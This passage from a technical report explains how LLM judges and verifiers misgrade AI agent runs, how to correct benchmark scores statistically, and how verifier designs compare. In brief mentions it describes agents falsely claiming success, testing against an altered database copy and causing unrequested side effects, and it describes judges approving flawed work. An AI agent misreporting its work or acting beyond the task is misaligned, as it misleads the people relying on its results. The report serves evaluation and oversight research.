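where *r* is the reported score, *a* is the share of correct work that the verifier accepts, and *f* is its false-accept rate. In the earlier example, where *r* was 56.5%, the correction recovers the agent's true rate: (0.565 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.165 ÷ 0.55 = 0.30.

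Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease, and derived the adjustment.

The formula fails if *a* equals *f*, because the verifier then passes the same share of runs however well the agent did. It is also of little use when the two are close. In TeamBench, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 81% of correct work and 77% of failed work, so the correction would multiply any error in the reported score by about 23.

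### How uncertain is the corrected score?

The correction requires measuring *a* and *f* on runs with reference labels, which are rarely plentiful. If the 40% false-accept rate came from 50 failed runs, its 95% confidence interval would be about ±14 points. The correction multiplies that uncertainty by (1 − *s*) ÷ (*a* − *f*), or 1.27, so the corrected score is 30% ± 17 points even if *a* and *r* are known exactly. Reducing this to ±5 points would take about 600 failed runs.

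If *a* were also estimated from 50 correct runs and the agent attempted 200 tasks, the interval would widen to ±22 points. People who labelled a random sample of 100 of the agent's runs would get 30% ± 9 points from those labels alone. With a verifier this weak, it is better to use the labels to score the agent directly.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the condition under which correcting a judge's scores works better than estimating the success rate directly from the same number of human labels. Suppose the judge can check unlimited runs and is equally accurate on correct and failed work. The judge helps most when the agent succeeds half the time, and even then it must be right more than 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the correction is better for agents with success rates between about 17% and 83%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where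 people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, which also tests chatbot answers.

Choosing the right mix of failed and correct runs to label also helps. In the example, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-accept rate, so labelling 84 failed runs and 16 correct ones would give an interval of ±15 points with unlimited judged runs, compared with ±18 for 50 of each.

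Medical surveys have the same problem when they rely on imperfect tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

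### Four corrected scores for one web agent

Fara-7B's two very different WebVoyager scores illustrate correction with real error rates. The two sets of human-labelled runs in CUAVerifierBench provide error rates for both verifiers. The intervals below are approximate and cover sampling error only.

| Verifier and reported score | Source of error rates | Correct work accepted | False-accept rate | Corrected score | 95% interval |
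|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, 74.6% | WebTailBench, 140 runs | 76% | 45% | 95% | 65% to 100% |
| WebVoyager judge, 74.6% | Online-Mind2Web, 106 runs | 88% | 60% | 52% | 16% to 88% |
| Universal Verifier, 37.9% | WebTailBench, 140 runs | 68% | 1% | 55% | 45% to 65% |
| Universal Verifier, 37.9% | Online-Mind2Web, 106 runs | 69% | 8% | 49% | 30% to 68% |

The original judge's score is of very little use after correction, because the judge's *a* − *f* is only about 0.3 and the correction more than triples any error in the score. The two corrected values differ by 43 points, and sampling error alone could explain most of that difference, since the Online-Mind2Web set has only about 17 correct runs. The Universal Verifier's corrected scores are closer together and suggest that Fara-7B succeeded about half the time.

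That estimate still assumes that the error rates carry over to WebVoyager, and GPT-5's scores there show that they don't always. The same rates correct the original judge's 90.6% to 147% or 109%, and the Universal Verifier's 71.0% to 104% or 103%. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below 0% or above 100% means the error rates are incompatible with the reported score. Sampling error could explain 103%, 104% and 109%, but probably not 147%. Error rates that are just as wrong can also produce a corrected score between 0% and 100%, and the problem is then not visible from the score.

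The corrected score also depends on the reference labels. The Online-Mind2Web rates in the table use the annotators' revised labels. Rosset and colleagues report that, measured against the annotators' first labels, the Universal Verifier accepted only 38% of correct runs and 5% of failed ones. Correcting the verifier's 37.9% score for Fara-7B with those rates gives almost 100%.

### One correction for all agents can't fix a ranking

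If a benchmark uses the same error rates for every agent, the correction subtracts one number from every score and divides every result by another. The agents stay in the same order, and the gaps between their scores grow.

In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, Agent B led the better Agent A by 62% to 57.5% because the verifier passed more of B's failures. Correcting both scores with the average false-accept rate of 30% gives B 49% and A 42%, which widens B's false lead from 4.5 points to about 7. The true scores can be recovered only by correcting each agent's score with its own false-accept rate.

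*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same effect with real models. Two judges marked answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
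| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong result much worse. Mistral Large's *a* − *f* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. The last method, explained below, identified the right leader but overstated its lead.

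Fiedler recommends checking whether *a* − *f* differs between models before applying the same correction to them, but passing this check isn't enough. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

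Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't need separate error rates. People label a random sample of the agent's runs, and the judge checks those runs as well as many unlabelled ones. The average difference between the human and judge verdicts then corrects the judge's score:

estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on labelled runs)

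Suppose people label 100 runs and pass 30. The judge passes 56 of the same runs, 28 of them wrongly, and it passes 565 of 1,000 unlabelled runs. Correcting the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs by its error on the labelled ones gives an estimated true pass rate of 56.5% + (30% − 56%) = 30.5%.

The corrected score's 95% interval is about ±10 points, slightly wider than the ±9 from the human labels alone. This judge disagrees with people so often that the correction adds more uncertainty than the extra runs remove.

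*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight, λ, that determines how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs − judge's pass rate on labelled runs)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and when λ is 1, it is the same as the original method's. The best λ here is about 0.41, which gives 30% + 0.41 × (56.5% − 56%) = 30.2%, with an interval of about ±8 points. The judge's 1,100 verdicts narrow the interval by only about one point on each side.

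The labelled runs must be representative of the runs that the benchmark scores. Suppose they came from an easier set of tasks, where the same agent succeeded 50% of the time and the verifier's error rates were still 5% and 40%. The verifier would pass 67.5% of those runs, so the original method would subtract 17.5 points instead of 26.5 and estimate 39% instead of 30%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers Rogan-Gladen for this reason, because developers often reuse an old labelled set when they score new test data.

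The Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse labels from another agent or set of tasks if the verifier's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each agent, but it allows the error rates to differ between agents. Prediction-powered inference therefore seems safer for ranking agents, because judges often pass a larger share of a stronger agent's incorrect solutions.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

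Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. They considered pass/fail verdicts and a random sample of human labels for the agent under test, with no assumption that the judge's error rates carry over from other agents. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. However many runs the judge checks, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

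1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

times their number. The correlation follows from the quantities already defined:

ρ² = *s* × (1 − *s*) × (*a* − *f*)² ÷ (*r* × (1 − *r*))

For the example verifier, ρ² is 0.26, so combining its verdicts with 100 human labels can give at most the precision of 135 human labels alone. With the pooled TeamBench verifiers, the equivalent would be about 120 labels. On the 140 WebTailBench runs, it would be about 111 with the WebVoyager judge using GPT-4o and about 184 with the Universal Verifier.

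The main result of Dorner and colleagues applies when the agent succeeds at the task at least as often as the judge agrees with the reference labels. If the judge agrees with those labels at least half the time, ρ² is at most 0.5, so using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

Suppose an agent fails 10 of 100 runs and the judge makes 10 errors. The judge is most informative if it catches all ten failures and wrongly rejects ten correct runs. Even then, half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with its verdicts give an estimate as precise as 180 human labels alone. If all ten errors were false accepts, the judge would pass every run. It would still agree with the human labels 90% of the time, but its verdicts would not reduce the number of labels needed.

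In their experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when the best models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The saving grew slightly when the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict, but it still stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model under test.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't always apply. A judge that makes half as many errors as the agent could reduce the number of labels needed to as little as a quarter, and some tasks are much easier to check than to do. The limit also doesn't apply to many current agent benchmarks, because agents succeed less often than judges agree with the labels. The TeamBench figure shows that this doesn't guarantee a large saving in labels. Those verifiers were right 63% of the time, and the teams succeeded only 28% of the time.

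### What should a benchmark report?

Readers can correct a score themselves if the benchmark publishes a few numbers with it:

- **Both error rates, for each agent.** A false-accept rate alone isn't enough, because the formula also needs the share of correct work that the verifier accepts.
- **Error rates by type of task.** The rates can differ widely between tasks, as they did on AgentRewardBench, so an average applies only to a similar mix. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that allows a judge's accuracy to vary between groups of outputs.
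- **Sample sizes.** Readers need the number of correct and failed runs behind each rate, as well as the number of runs behind the score. The counts themselves are better than percentages because they also allow readers to calculate the intervals.
- **Abstentions and unfinished runs.** The benchmark can count an abstention as a fail, but it must do so both when measuring the error rates and when scoring the agent. Dropping abstentions can bias a comparison if the judge abstains more often on some agents than on others. Unfinished runs matter too, since they made up between 3.4% and 17.0% of the runs that Rosset and colleagues rescored.
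- **The verifier's exact version.** This includes the model, the prompt and the evidence the verifier sees. At its WebTailBench error rates, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 would give an agent with a 50% success rate a score of 33%. Correcting that score with the rates of the GPT-4o version would give −39%.
- **The source of the reference labels.** Readers should know who labelled the runs, and whether they had seen the verifier's verdict first.

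For the prediction-powered example, two sentences would be enough: "The judge passed 565 of 1,000 runs. On 100 other randomly chosen runs by the same agent, it passed 28 of 30 correct runs and 28 of 70 failed ones, and never abstained."

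## Which designs lower the false-accept rate, and what do they cost?

Verifiers accept less incorrect work when they list the requirements first, match evidence to each one, and inspect the application itself instead of a recording. These designs use more compute than a single call to a judge, and some also reject more correct work.

### How the Universal Verifier checks a web run

The Universal Verifier from Rosset and colleagues splits the judgement into stages:

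1. A model reads only the task and writes a list of criteria, each worth some points.
2. It scores the criteria from the agent's actions and messages, without any screenshots.
3. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each.
4. It notes what those screenshots show and scores the criteria again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts.
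5. It searches the run for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
6. It decides separately whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Most of these stages fix a specific mistake in earlier versions. When one call both wrote and applied the criteria, the model wrote lenient ones that the agent had already met. Early criteria also included things nobody had requested. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. A correct run lost points under the old criteria for leaving out ticket prices and web links, so it failed with 5 out of 9. The same run passed under the new criteria with 5 out of 6.

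Scoring twice helps expose invented claims, because a claim may look well supported until the model compares it with the screenshots. Choosing screenshots for each criterion allows an early screenshot to count even in a long run. The search for side effects covers mistakes that no list of criteria would anticipate. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent put the part in the shopping cart.

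This design produced the low false-accept rates seen earlier, 1% on WebTailBench and 8% on Online-Mind2Web, but also had false-reject rates of 32% and 31%. The 1%, averaged over three repetitions, amounts to less than one false accept among about 59 failed runs, so the true rate could easily be several percent.

### Does the design matter more than the model?

Rosset and colleagues attribute the gains to the design rather than the model. They also ran the Universal Verifier on other models, so this claim can be checked directly on the 140 WebTailBench runs. The last column is calculated from the two error rates.

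| Model | Verifier | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager judge | 45% | 24% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% | 76% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 73% |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager judge | 10% | 44% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 0% | 28% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | Universal Verifier | 5% | 21% | 87% |

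(GPT-5.2's rates differ slightly from the 1% and 32% above because they come from a separate test.)

When run on the same model as the older judge, the Universal Verifier had lower rates of both errors in all three comparisons, which supports the claim about design. But the choice of model affected false accepts at least as much. The Universal Verifier passed 36% of failed work with GPT-4o and none with GPT-5.2, while the much simpler WebVoyager judge passed 10% with GPT-5.2.

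Even with better criteria, written by GPT-5.2, the weaker GPT-4o still passed 34% of failed work, so most of its errors probably came from misreading the evidence. The published tests swap models but don't remove the stages one at a time. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better criteria produced about half of the improvement in kappa.

The first author also used the 140 runs to develop the Universal Verifier, revising it over three weeks and 32 experiments and checking its agreement with the runs' labels. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. The two older judges were not tuned on these runs, so the table probably exaggerates the Universal Verifier's lead.

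The Online-Mind2Web runs are a fairer test. The false-accept rate is low whether measured against the annotators' first labels or their revised ones, but the false-reject rate drops from 62% to 31% when the revised labels are used.

Some of that strictness may be fixable. Rosset and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 continue improving the verifier, and automatically undid any change that raised the false-accept rate. Claude's most effective change passed the criteria score to the final stage. If a run had earned at least 95% of the points, the verifier had to name a specific serious fault before failing it. The gains are hard to measure precisely because the same prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 on different occasions.

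A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes about 65 model calls, while the WebVoyager judge takes one. Most of the 65 calls only rate screenshots for relevance, which a smaller model can do, and these can all run in parallel.

### Self-grounded verification: describing success first

Andrade and colleagues propose self-grounded verification to counter agreement bias, the tendency to approve flawed work. It needs only one extra call. The judge first sees the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful run should involve. In a second call, it reads the whole run along with that description and gives a verdict.

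The description and the verdict must come from separate calls. When Andrade and colleagues asked for both together, the model tended to fit its description to what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues had the same problem with their criteria.

The method lowered the false-accept rate by 8 to 25 percentage points in all 14 settings tested. The false-reject rate rose by 1 to 6 points in 13 settings and fell by 3 points in the other. These are seven of the settings, averaged over web and desktop tasks.

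| Judge | False accepts before | False accepts after | False rejects before | False rejects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 30% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 46% | 8% | 11% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 38% | 27% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

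GPT-5 gained fewer points than GPT-4.1 mini, but it started with fewer false accepts. False accepts fell by about 40% for both models.

On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false-accept rate of 29% when it described success first (self-grounded verification), compared with 45% when it used extended reasoning instead. The rate was 47% when the model used criteria that researchers had written for the benchmark rather than its own description.

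Some new false rejects are debatable. Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest item of some kind and buys the first search result without comparing prices. If that item happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark passes the run, but a judge that has just listed "sort by price" as a step will often fail it. The rejection counts as an error because the user got the right item, even though the agent found it by luck.

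### What happens when the verifier supervises an agent?

Andrade and colleagues also let the verifier send agents back to work. On VisualWebArena, the verifier checked the run whenever the agent marked the task as finished, and if it judged the task incomplete, it explained what was missing. On OSWorld, it checked every five steps.

| Set-up | VisualWebArena success rate | OSWorld success rate | Tokens used on VisualWebArena |
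|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45% | 22% | 1× |
| With ordinary verifier | 46% | 24% | 1.5× |
| With self-grounded verifier | 54% | 27% | 2.2× |

The ordinary verifier increased token use by half but brought almost no benefit, because it accepted so many failed runs that the agent rarely got useful feedback.

False rejects did little harm. The self-grounded verifier objected to correct work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded on nearly all of these after some extra checking, and only 0.8% of tasks went from success to failure. Accurate objections turned failure into success on about 10% of tasks. Feedback doesn't always help, since removing a weak verifier raised the score in the TeamBench ablation. Whether it helps probably depends a great deal on how accurate the objections are.

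The evidence from robotics is more limited. A robot arm that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it succeeded in 24% of attempts alone, 16% with the ordinary verifier and 32% with the self-grounded one. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the gain over the robot alone is only four successes and could be due to chance.

### VeriCUA: inspecting the application itself

Screenshots can't show whether a program saved a file correctly. VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, checks the computer or phone after the agent finishes. It can take new screenshots, read files and query databases, but it can't change anything.

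VeriCUA first finds out which applications are installed and where they store their data. It then lists requirements, chooses a way to check each one, and uses what it finds to decide what to inspect next. This differs from the two previous designs, which write their criteria before seeing what the agent did. Each mandatory requirement must come from the user's instruction, which guards against invented ones. Information about the applications can only affect where VeriCUA looks.

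Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict:

- The agent's own claim can suggest where to look, but it can't confirm a requirement. (Veritas gives its graders a similar rule.)
- A lasting record, such as a saved file or database entry, can confirm a requirement by itself.
- Two separate checks must contradict a requirement before VeriCUA marks it as unmet.
- The run passes if every mandatory requirement is confirmed and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

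In one phone task, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. A model judge and a model-written checking program both passed the run, but VeriCUA found the three clips in the phone's media store and failed it.

On OSWorld, VeriCUA had a false-accept rate of 13.9%, half the screenshot-only judge's 27.9%, but that judge is a weak baseline. A model that wrote a checking program without first exploring the application had a rate of 25.9%, only slightly lower than the judge's.

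### What do the abstentions hide?

The published rates count VeriCUA's abstentions, 22% of the OSWorld runs, as fails. The reported figures are detailed enough to recover the approximate counts.

| Reference label | VeriCUA passed | VeriCUA failed | VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (160 runs) | 114 | 4 | 42 |
| Failed (201 runs) | 28 | 136 | 37 |

The two error rates change considerably with the treatment of the 79 abstentions.

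| Treatment of abstentions | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as fails (published) | 14% | 29% |
| Leave out | 17% | 3% |
| Count as passes | 32% | 2.5% |
| Send to a person who always judges correctly | 14% | 2.5% |
| *Model judge, no abstentions* | *28%* | *25%* |

VeriCUA still has a lower false-accept rate than the judge when its abstentions are left out, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The judge had to decide all 361 runs, including the 79 on which VeriCUA abstained because it found too little evidence. The judge's error rates might also be lower if only the other 282 runs were counted.

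Almost all of VeriCUA's false rejects are abstentions. It wrongly rejected only about 4 of the 118 correct runs that it decided. VeriCUA is therefore much more useful when someone can review its abstentions, although reviewing them would not catch the 28 false accepts. About 18 of those 28 were errors by the official grader. The judge's 27.9% false-accept rate has not been corrected for such errors and may include some of the same runs.

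Better access to evidence reduced the abstentions. On phone tasks, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could only see the screen, and 82% when it could also read files and databases. Its false-reject rate fell from 42% to 12% without an increase in false accepts, of which there were still only three.

VeriCUA helps less when it can't reach the application. Sun and colleagues also tested it on OSReward, a set of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels. With Gemini 3 Flash, VeriCUA had a balanced accuracy of 86.3%. The same model reached 88.2% with a single call, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 90.0%. On the hardest 284 runs, VeriCUA beat the single Gemini call (68.3% against 65.2%), but Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher, at 69.7%. For recorded runs, a stronger model with a simple prompt therefore seems better, especially as VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per run.

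With live access, it is much cheaper. A check on a phone task took about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier: finer scores for choosing between attempts

Some systems have an agent attempt a task several times and then pick the best attempt. An ordinary judge that scores each attempt from 1 to 5 often gives two attempts the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses information that such scores omit.

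Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely one. LLM-as-a-Verifier, released in July 2026, averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another attempt 80% and 20%. An ordinary judge would give both a 5, but their weighted scores are 4.6 and 4.8.

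The method also uses a 20-point scale, repeats each comparison, and scores three criteria separately: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output is correct, and whether its logs are free of errors. On pairs of one correct and one failed attempt at the same command-line task, each change raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by one to four percentage points, to 77–78%.

Kwok and colleagues scored one pair of attempts 100 times with each method. The agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In the failed attempt, the agent had tested its query against an altered copy of the database.

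| Method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1–5 score | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted 1–5 score | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted 1–20 score | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge would have been right about 56 times if its ties had been broken at random, so the finer score helps. But the finer score also favored the failed attempt 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

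These results provide little evidence about false accepts. A verifier can pick the better of two attempts by scoring it higher, even if it would pass both. Passing or failing a single attempt requires a threshold that works across tasks, and a score of 4.6 might indicate a wrong solution on one task and a correct one on another. Kwok and colleagues don't report pass/fail error rates.

Choosing among attempts also can't help when every attempt is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of single attempts. Choosing among five attempts raised this to 86.5%, while choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have reached 92.1%. The system still submitted wrong work on 13.5% of tasks. On 7.9% of tasks, none of the five attempts was correct, and on the other 5.6%, the system chose a wrong attempt when a correct one was available.

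The number of verifier calls rises quickly with the number of attempts. Five attempts make ten pairs, and scoring each pair eight times on three criteria takes 240 calls. When there are many attempts, comparing them only with a few early leaders avoids many of these calls. In a test with 20 attempts per task, using three leaders cut the comparisons to 36% of the full set and lowered the success rate only from 67.4% to 66.2%.

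The method needs the model's token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. As a workaround, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash turn it into a weighted score. This ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores.

### E-valuator: a guarantee about the other error

E-valuator relies on another verifier to score the run after each step and decides when the scores are bad enough to stop the agent.

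Sadhuka and colleagues use runs with known outcomes to learn which sequences of scores are typical of failed runs and which are typical of successful ones. After each step of a new run, their method, E-valuator, calculates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. It flags the run if this ratio crosses a threshold.

To set the threshold, they take the highest ratio that each successful run in the collection reached and choose a value that few of those runs exceeded. The highest ratio matters because a long run is checked many times, and each check could raise a false alarm.

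The user chooses a limit, say 5%, on the chance of flagging a successful run, and a confidence level, say 95%. With at least that confidence, the threshold keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit. This guarantee holds for any verifier, however bad, provided that new successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A new agent or a new kind of task could break that condition.

This limits false rejects but not false accepts, so a verifier that passed every run would satisfy it. For the 5% limit and 95% confidence, E-valuator needs data from at least 59 successful runs, and with fewer it passes every run.

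On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. E-valuator flagged 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones, so its false-accept rate was 22%. A simple cut-off on the raw scores flagged 84% of failed runs, but also 60% of successful ones.

Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. The same calculation would then require at least 59 *failed* runs to guarantee a false-accept rate of 5% or less with 95% confidence. The risk would also reverse, because a verifier could meet the guarantee by rejecting everything.

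The extra calculations run on an ordinary laptop, but the underlying verifier has to score every step. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping suspected bad runs early saved 16% of the tokens, but it also stopped some good runs, which lowered the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%.

### Which trade is worthwhile?

The error rates in this table come from different tasks and agents, so they shouldn't be used to rank the designs.

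| Design | Evidence used | False accepts | False rejects | Abstentions | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | Actions, final answer and the most relevant screenshots for each criterion | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% | None | About 65 calls for a run with 47 screenshots |
| Self-grounded verification (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Actions, all screenshots and a description of success | 24%, down from 45% | 12%, up from 6% | None | One extra call |
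| VeriCUA (OSWorld) | Live application, files and databases | 14%, or 17% of decided runs | 29%, or 3% of decided runs | 22% | About 39,000 tokens on phone tasks |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | Two attempts side by side | Not measured | Not measured | None | Up to 240 calls to choose among five attempts |
| E-valuator (HotpotQA) | Another verifier's score after each step | 22% | 31%, with a set limit of 40% | None | A verifier call per step, plus very little |

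The value of a stricter verifier depends on the agent's success rate and on how much harm each type of error does. For example, the two versions of the Universal Verifier in the earlier table have almost the same balanced accuracy but different error rates. The GPT-5 version passed 5% of failed work and rejected 21% of correct work, while the GPT-5.2 version passed no failed work and rejected 28% of correct work.

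For an agent that succeeds half the time, switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 would prevent about 2.5 false accepts in every 100 runs and add 3.5 false rejects. The switch pays off if a false accept does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a false reject. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, it prevents one false accept and adds 5.6 false rejects, so a false accept would have to be more than five times as harmful. (The difference in false accepts rests on only three runs, so these figures are rough.)

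Self-grounded verification is much easier to justify, and it is the obvious first change for anyone already using a model judge. With GPT-4.1 mini judging the same 80% agent, it would prevent five false accepts per 100 runs and add about three false rejects. Simple programs, such as the rule that catches forbidden database changes or the word-count detector for false claims of success, cost even less to run and can be used alongside any of these designs.

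A strict verifier makes most sense when correct work is easy to replace. Developers who collect successful runs to train a new model can tolerate losing some good ones, but a false accept trains the model on a mistake. If an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o would accept 38 correct runs and about 22 failed ones at its WebTailBench error rates. The Universal Verifier would accept about 34 correct runs and between zero and four failed ones, depending on which of its two false-accept rates applies.

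When the agent can try again, a false reject usually wastes only some time and tokens, as it did with the supervised web agents. It is more serious when the rejection is final, as when a company blocks a valid refund. VeriCUA suits such cases if the company can give it access to the database and has staff to review the abstentions. E-valuator suits long runs that are expensive to continue, where the main risk is stopping an agent that would have succeeded.
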